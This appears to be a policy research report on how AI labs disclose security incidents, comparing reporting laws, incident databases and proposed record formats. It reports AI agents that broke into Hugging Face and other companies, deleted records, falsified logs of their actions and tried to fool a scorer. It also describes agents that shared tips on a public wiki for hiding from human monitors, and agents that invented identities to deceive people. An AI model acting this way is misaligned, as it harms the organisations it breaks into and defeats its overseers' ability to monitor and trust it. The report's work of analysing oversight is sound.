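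| US securities rules (Form 8-K) | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The whole filing |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Whatever those people pass on |
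| California's data breach law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Notices on the attorney general's website |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA), once final | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Anonymised summaries |

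Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies don't have to report anything until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The draft rule covers most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to the leading labs.

SB 315 also provides for audits. These could matter more than its reporting duty, because an auditor who reads a lab's incident log would see events the lab never had to report. The audits would add to the public record only if the auditor published something about those events.

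### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, and most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone was hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI applied the definition to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report anything.

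The definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of these events happened at Hugging Face.

The only other way to qualify is through deception. A model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

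In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought that completing a test with stolen answers might count as deception, but that the agents might also have just used every available means to solve the task. The case for deception grew stronger in August, when METR reported that some agents had falsified the record of their actions and that many had joined the attack to try to fool the scorer.

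The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a target inside a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, it did not design the test to make them escape and attack a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition. Arnold and Llerena note that the breach injured nobody and cost little, far short of mass casualties. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone can't be enough. One could reply that the legal test is the risk an incident demonstrates, which can be much greater than the harm it did. Hundreds of agents that nobody was directing got administrator-level access to a company's machines, and they might have done the same to a hospital. Both readings seem reasonable, and in practice the lab's own lawyers apply the test first.

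California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because the law requires not much more than the date and a short description. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and announced it the next day, two weeks before a report would have been due, so the law would have added almost nothing to what the public knew about this breach.

The definition matters more for incidents that a lab prefers not to announce. Google, for example, did not disclose Gemini's three break-ins until a newspaper asked. They injured nobody, and if Google's account of them is accurate, it had no duty to report them to California.

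### Stolen weights count only if somebody is hurt

The state laws treat stolen weights in much the same way. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a lab's best model and used it quietly, the theft would not count as a "critical safety incident", even though it would be the worst security incident the lab could have. The lab would have to report it only if the stolen model later killed or injured someone and the lab found out. By then, the report would be too late to help anyone protect the weights.

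New York's legislature originally chose a broader definition. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 included theft of model weights and serious failures of a lab's controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this with California's definition. The original wording did not require an injury, though it would still have left room for argument.

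The EU's rules are better here. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the copying of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta has not, so it must still report serious incidents under the Act's general duty, but the Code's deadlines don't bind it. It is less clear how far the Act or the Code applies to models never released in Europe, and a lab's unreleased models are often its most capable.

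CIRCIA could close part of the gap in the United States. A theft of weights would probably be a substantial loss of confidentiality, which the draft rule covers whether or not anyone was injured. The report would go to CISA in confidence.

The disclosure rules cover theft of research secrets even less. If OpenAI's 2023 forum break-in happened today, the state AI laws would not apply, because the hacker took no weights and hurt nobody. Data breach laws would apply only if the messages contained personal data. OpenAI's executives decided that they had nobody outside the company to warn, and US law still applies roughly the same standard to privately owned labs.

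### The wiki that OpenAI did not count

The case of the agents that took over a German wiki shows what happens when a company alone decides what counts as an incident. The wiki, DseWiki, was a largely dormant programming site that anyone could edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, attributes the discovery to the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents were apparently taking a web research test and had found that they could exchange messages by editing public pages.

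Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers found agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, sharing tips on how to cheat, hack and hide from human monitors. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

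The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but it agrees with what unnamed employees told Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September. The employees said they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its first statement, it did not say when it had learned of the activity.

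OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

The first reason has some merit, because anyone may edit an open wiki and the agents needed no stolen password. But the moderators had made it clear that they wanted the pages gone, and the agents carried on. The second reason is weaker, because if a lab leaves out incidents because they resemble earlier ones, outsiders can't learn how often the problem recurs, and a repeated failure is usually more worrying than a single one. The messages on the wiki were also an early sign of the behaviour that preceded the Hugging Face breach, where agents again coordinated through a shared message board.

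US law probably did not require OpenAI to report the wiki incident either. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The agents' tips on avoiding human monitors might well count as deception, but it would be hard to argue that edits to a programming wiki demonstrate a catastrophic risk.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it came in the summer, so that the EU's rule worked as intended and a regulator knew about the incident well before the public did, or came after the Reuters story and contained nothing that reporters had not already uncovered. They know about the report only because journalists asked.

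Legislators had less success than the Commission. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and the company refused to answer. Companies aren't obliged to reply to such letters.

The wiki was probably not the only site involved. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company ran the agents. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

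### OpenAI writes its own rule

OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. The oldest dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file.

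Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable.

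OpenAI's framework is an improvement because it covers misbehaviour that did no damage, which the state laws largely ignore. But the cases it sets no deadline for are the ones most likely to involve a break-in at another organisation. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could go undisclosed for months without OpenAI departing from the framework. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it said the first six were not a complete list and did not reflect the full range of severity.

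OpenAI has said it wants firmer criteria too. It plans to develop them with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If those reports are confidential, they will inform officials but won't add to the public record.

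### What changes when a lab sells shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought it under securities rules that already applied to Google's parent Alphabet and to Meta. The most important of these for security incidents is the duty to file a Form 8-K. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cyber incident is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it is, the company must describe the incident publicly within four business days.

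For a company whose value depends on a few models, a theft of weights would very likely be material. If so, Anthropic would have to tell investors about a theft that the state AI laws would not require it to disclose. But the US attorney general can delay the filing, normally for up to 120 days in total, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security, and a theft by a foreign state is the obvious case for a delay.

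The rule is a poor fit for breaches caused by AI agents. It defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own systems or the information in them. When Claude got into other organisations' databases, it endangered their systems rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic might still have to tell investors about such a breach if it led to a large lawsuit or lost customers, but the four-day deadline would probably not apply.

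*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single AI incident at a company as large as Alphabet may be too small relative to its revenue to count as material. The same breach could therefore be reportable at a small listed lab but not at Alphabet.

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, must also set out the material risks. Companies often describe risks as things that could happen, which can mislead investors if those things have already happened. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had disclosed four breaches by its agents, and outsiders had used Claude Mythos without permission. A warning that its agents "might" enter other companies' systems would therefore not have been enough by itself. After listing, a company must describe its material risks and how it manages cybersecurity in its annual reports, and update the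 risks in its quarterly reports.

### Half of AI incidents match no warning to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well such risk warnings cover the incidents that occur. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two AI models, checked against a human on samples, sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk. The team could then see whether a company had warned about a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred, whether it warned about that risk in its next regular filing, and whether it reported the specific incident.

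For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after:

| | Warned about this type of risk before | Had not warned before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company never mentioned. Most of the others were covered only by a general warning. Companies reported just 33 incidents (1.7 percent), and another 23 led a company to rewrite its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

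In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, a group that includes errors and security vulnerabilities, but for only 2 percent of harms to society such as disinformation. The paper's explanation is that companies add a risk to their filings once it could cost them money. Companies have also begun to warn about more kinds of risk, and the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

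More warnings do not necessarily mean more information. *Whose Risks Count?* estimated how many warnings would match incidents by chance by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. In the shuffled data, 54 percent of system failures had a matching earlier warning, compared with 62 percent in the real data. Most of the apparent foresight about system failures could therefore come from companies warning about many things at once. The paper also cites earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to warn about cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

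The study has several limits as a guide to lab security. Most of its incidents are events such as car crashes and misleading search results, not break-ins. It leaves out privately owned companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic, even though OpenAI had more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet. The databases rely on news coverage, so the study can't show how companies treat incidents that reporters never find. The study also matches warnings to incidents by type of risk, and a stricter match would have counted even fewer incidents as covered.

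### What the rules add to the public record

Data breach laws add the most to the public record, but mainly through thefts of personal data, which reveal little about how well a lab protects its weights. The laws also differ in which data they cover. The GDPR counts the names and email addresses that OpenAI lost through Mixpanel as personal data, while California's law generally applies only to more sensitive information, such as a password or social security number.

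These laws also fit agent-caused breaches poorly, because the duty to notify normally falls on the organisation that held the data. When Claude broke into a company's database, that duty fell on the company, which may not have noticed the breach. The lab knows what its agent read, but it may have no duty under these laws to tell the people affected.

Securities rules also require listed companies, but not private ones, to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic will have to publish some incidents that a privately owned competitor could keep secret, so its record may begin to look worse for reasons unrelated to its defences. Comparing Anthropic's incidents before and after November 2026 has the same problem, because the company must disclose more of the later ones.

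The state AI laws and the EU's rules mainly add to what officials know. California's anonymised summaries could eventually show whether serious incidents are becoming more common across the industry, which scattered news stories can't do reliably, but they won't help anyone compare labs. The reporting threshold is so high that most of the agent-caused breaches of 2026 apparently would not have counted, so a year without reports to California would be weak evidence that labs were secure.

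No disclosure rule can make a lab report incidents it hasn't detected. If a law forced the invented Labs A and B to publish every incident they detected, the public would see 16 at Lab A and 12 at Lab B, and would still wrongly think Lab B was more secure.

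## What disclosure practices and databases would support sounder inference?

Incident counts would be far more informative if labs also published how much of their activity they monitor and how many breaches their monitoring misses. Suppose Lab A detected 16 incidents and published a detection rate of 80 percent, while Lab B detected 12 and published a rate of 30 percent. Anyone could then estimate that Lab A had 20 incidents and Lab B had 40, and would correctly rank Lab B as having more even though it detected fewer.

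The main incident databases don't publish such figures. Some compile news reports and other public documents, and those that receive reports from companies keep the names or the contents private.

### Five collections of incidents

| Collection | How entries arrive | What counts as one entry | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit articles, and editors review them | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, or sometimes a cluster of them | Events no contributor has read about |
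| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software gathers news, and AI models classify it | A group of articles about the same event | Events outside the news |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit a report | An attack or accident involving an AI-enabled system | Incidents nobody volunteers; names are removed |
| VERIS Community Database | Verizon's project records publicly disclosed incidents | A security incident, with a separate mark if data leaked | Incidents nobody disclosed |
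| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Member companies share information voluntarily | No published unit | Companies outside the agreement; the public sees no entries |

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84 percent. Most of these contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about it, so their reading habits affect the database's count.

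The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, covers more news but contains many more duplicates. Mengesha's team searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Duplicate reports also inflate counts of ordinary data breaches. By August 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breaches* contained 103,883 official notifications of 39,116 separate breaches. Much of the difference is presumably due to companies notifying several authorities about the same breach.

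MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched an incident-sharing scheme with more than 15 companies in October 2024. Organisations that submit incidents are considered for membership, according to Dark Reading, and members receive anonymised data about other incidents, which gives companies a reason to contribute. MITRE (2024) lists the affected system, the attacker and how the incident was detected as useful details to share. These details would help readers judge a lab's security, but only if they knew which lab the report concerned.

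The VERIS Community Database handles case selection best. Verizon chooses most cases at random from public reports and labels the healthcare and high-priority cases it adds deliberately. It has also published the figures researchers need to keep those additions from distorting their results. For 2017, for example, 455 of 1,826 candidate cases came from healthcare. However, even a perfect random sample of public incidents provides no direct evidence about hidden ones.

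VERIS also has a better format for security incidents than the OECD's common reporting format. Each VERIS record covers the actor, the action, the affected asset and how it was affected, according to *Data Breach Databases*. The OECD format has 29 fields, but Bieringer and colleagues note that none covers the attacker or their abilities. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a lab lost data to an amateur or to a foreign intelligence service.

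The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have done so, but it gives no counts. These categories would probably cover an agent that breaks into another company, but they don't obviously cover the theft of research secrets from a staff forum.

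### Three OECD entries, two causes

Two entries from August 2026 in the OECD's monitor almost certainly overlap, which shows how hard it is to count incidents from news. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* describes breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during Irregular's tests. *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* describes hacking by models from the same three companies, and adds the UK government test in which agents invented identities to deceive software developers.

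The second entry also says that the UK institute revealed all of these incidents, but the institute had reported only those in its own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes the cases, because internet access was a mistake in Irregular's tests and deliberate in the institute's. The entry's classification is also doubtful. It calls the event an incident while explaining that there was "no successful harm", and the monitor has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. AI models wrote the summaries, which may explain some of these errors.

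A further entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers Anthropic's first three breaches again.

Counting entries gives three incidents. Counting events gives at least six: three breaches at Anthropic, one each at OpenAI and Meta, and the episode in the UK test. Counting causes gives two: Irregular's open internet connection and the institute's decision to allow access.

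A database could support all three counts if every event had its own identifier and a link to its cause. Software security already uses a similar system, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, in which each publicly known flaw has a number. Labs could assign an identifier when they disclose an incident, and journalists and databases could then use the same one.

### What labs would need to publish

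Labs would first need a common definition of an incident, since Google and Anthropic treated very similar break-ins differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies filing official reports will interpret vague definitions differently, making the data hard to compare.

The next requirement is exposure, such as the number of agent runs in a year, together with the share of those runs that the lab monitored. If the lab chooses the monitored runs at random, outsiders can estimate the total:

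estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (share of activity monitored × share of incidents the monitor catches)

For example, a lab that monitors 20 percent of its runs, catches 90 percent of the breaches in them and finds nine breaches has probably had about 50.

A lab can estimate what share of breaches its monitor catches by planting simulated ones. If the monitor catches 24 out of 30, its catch rate is about 80 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 percent. The simulated breaches have to be as hard to notice as real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

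Anthropic has done something similar with real cases. Its search of about 481 million transcripts found the four known breaches again. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because a search that missed half of all such breaches would still find all four one time in 16, and staff knew about these four before they ran the search. Anthropic also tested several safeguards on the three breaches it had disclosed in July. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two.

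Reporting near misses would help outsiders estimate how often attacks succeed, which most directly reflects a lab's defences. Suppose two labs each had two breaches in a year, but one also stopped 198 attempts and the other only 18. Attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time at the first lab and 10 percent at the second. This comparison works only if both labs define an attempt the same way and notice most of the successful ones. A lab that counted every automated scan of its website as an attempt would report a misleadingly low success rate.

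Outsiders need separate dates for when an incident happened, when the lab detected it and when it became public, so that they can count it in the right year and tell slow detection from slow disclosure. They also need to know who detected it, so that they can compare the lab's log with what others found independently.

The root cause shows whether several incidents stem from one problem. Labs often need time to establish it, so they also need to publish corrections. For example, Anthropic's September account of the breach by Claude Opus 4.7 adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone who relied on the July version would have recorded a theft of information but not the deletion.

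Labs should also publish regular statements when they have found nothing, and say how thoroughly they searched. If a lab checks 1,000 randomly chosen runs out of a million and finds no breach, there could still be up to about 3,000 breaches in the full million (at 95 percent confidence). If it checks 100,000 and finds none, the limit falls to about 30. The lab could truthfully report "none found" in both cases, so readers need to know how many runs it checked. These limits assume that the check catches every breach in the runs examined, and they double if it catches only half.

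Labs have only begun to formalize how they disclose incidents. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since published its framework for misaligned models, and Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

### A minimal incident record

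Ten fields would cover most of what outsiders need to know about a single incident. The table fills them in for Claude Opus 4.7's breach, using Anthropic's July report and the summary of its September assessment. A dash marks an empty field.

| Field | What Anthropic published | What it left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Agent-caused breach; four runs against one company, counted as one incident | — |
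| When it happened | Between April and July 2026 | Dates of the four runs |
| When and how the lab detected it | 24 July, in a review of its own records; the affected organisations had not noticed | — |
| When others learned of it | Affected organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July | When this victim heard, since Anthropic could not reach one of the three at first |
| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.7, without the safeguards used in products | — |
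| What the attacker reached | Credentials and a production database; it took user data and deleted records | Number of people affected; whether the victim recovered the records |
| Controls that failed, and why | Open internet access; a fictional target with a real company's name; no stated limits on where to search | Which company caused the misunderstanding about internet access |
| What stopped the attack | — | What ended each run; the model did not stop on realising the target was real |
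| Exposure and monitoring | 141,006 runs reviewed afterwards | How often this test ran; what share of runs anyone watched live |
| Corrections | September: the model was reckless, and it had deleted records | — |

Anthropic published more than most labs do, but the record still has important gaps. The missing monitoring figure matters especially because each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an occasional check could have caught the attack in progress.

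Labs could produce much of this record with little extra work. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must already tell regulators when an incident happened, what harm it did, the chain of events and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The institute's list does not include exposure or the share of activity monitored.

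Arnold and Llerena would ask for more information about agents. After the Hugging Face breach, they wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The last question would be a good eleventh field, since OpenAI's earlier warnings were among the most revealing facts about the breach.

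### Who should collect the reports?

A reporting scheme modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System could collect near misses that lab staff would otherwise keep to themselves. NASA runs the system but doesn't regulate pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

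NASA's incident reporting system for pilots would need some changes to work for AI. Unlike pilots, engineers at AI labs have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so protection from retaliation would matter more than immunity from a regulator's fines. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protections for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside evaluators. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A pilot's report is hard to trace among the many that NASA receives, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so many people could guess which one a detailed report described.

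An independent investigation board would reveal much more about a single incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft is the best example, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecoms companies. The Board also could not compel companies to give evidence. A replacement would be more robust if a law guaranteed its independence and gave it that power, as the law does for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

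Ortega proposes giving a government agency similar powers over AI. Companies would have to report an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could examine the AI system and the company's documents. It could then require every relevant company to fix the weakness, not just the one that had the incident. But the proposal covers publicly released systems, so it would have missed most of the agent-caused breaches of 2026, which happened in testing. Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to systems companies use internally.

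For now, investigators can examine a lab only if it agrees. METR's investigators and their colleague from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

Auditors could examine every lab, including those with no known incident. They would read each lab's incident log, check it against a sample of raw records and simulate some breaches. They could then publish industry totals without revealing the details of any incident. Bieringer and colleagues similarly argue for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents.

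Industry totals would show whether breaches are becoming more common, but comparing labs would require the auditor to also publish a few figures for each lab, such as the share of activity monitored and the share of planted breaches caught. I think this would improve comparisons more than either of the other institutions would, because a confidential scheme hides the labs' names and a board investigates only incidents that somebody has noticed. The main risk is that labs would choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient.

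### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure can help attackers, which is a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret. But a lab can publish after the repair, and the ten-field record doesn't require instructions for exploiting the flaw. Monitoring figures are more sensitive because they could show a disloyal employee what isn't monitored. A lab could publish one overall percentage and give the breakdown only to an auditor.

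Disclosure can also put candid labs at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and the attention OpenAI and Anthropic received in 2026 supports this. Requiring every lab to disclose the same minimum would reduce the disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. This would protect candid labs well, but outsiders would lose the information they need to compare labs.

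The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing early warnings with each other and give officials too many trivial reports. It prefers that companies report near misses voluntarily. Its members would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but the worry about volume is reasonable for an agency that must respond to each report quickly. Near misses don't need a quick response, so labs could publish yearly totals of them, which would be enough to estimate how often attacks succeed.

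Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues explain that researchers can usually share and inspect the flawed part of a public program, but reproducing an attack on an AI model may require the model itself or its data. This is a serious obstacle to disclosing flaws in models. It matters less for most security incidents at labs because nobody needs the weights to confirm, for example, that an internet connection was open. Publishing the number of training runs could reveal something about a lab's research, but a rough range would be precise enough for most estimates.

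Gaming is harder to prevent. If people judge labs by their incident counts, a lab can report several breaches as one, classify a breach as a near miss or look less hard for breaches. Publishing exposure and monitoring figures makes some of these tricks visible but allows new ones, such as adding millions of harmless runs to lower the incident rate. Arnold and Llerena note that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, a company has a reason to do a superficial one or none. Gaming would be harder if an auditor chose which records to check without warning the lab, and if regulators penalised concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

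### Which practices have evidence behind them?

Adjusting for exposure has good support. It reversed the apparent trend in self-driving car crashes, and without it, studies of ordinary companies can make security spending look harmful. Random selection, as in the VERIS database, is justified by standard statistics. Independent investigation has a shorter record, but the reviews of Microsoft and OpenAI each corrected the company's explanation of what happened.

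The evidence for confidential, blame-free reporting is mixed. English hospitals that encouraged reporting reported somewhat more incidents, but hospitals' incident counts didn't track their death rates, so common definitions and exposure figures are not enough by themselves. The hospitals lacked a good measure of how many incidents went unreported.

Detection tests and "none found" statements could provide that measure, but nobody has shown that they make comparisons between labs more accurate. Public audits of labs' incident logs and published counts of near misses are also untested.

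A lab's claimed detection rate would be fairly easy to check. If a lab detects 80 percent of its agent-caused breaches, its log should already contain about 80 percent of the breaches that outsiders discover independently. An auditor could make this comparison every year. If the log contained only a third of those breaches, the lab would have overstated its detection rate, and outsiders would know to raise their estimate of how many incidents it had missed.
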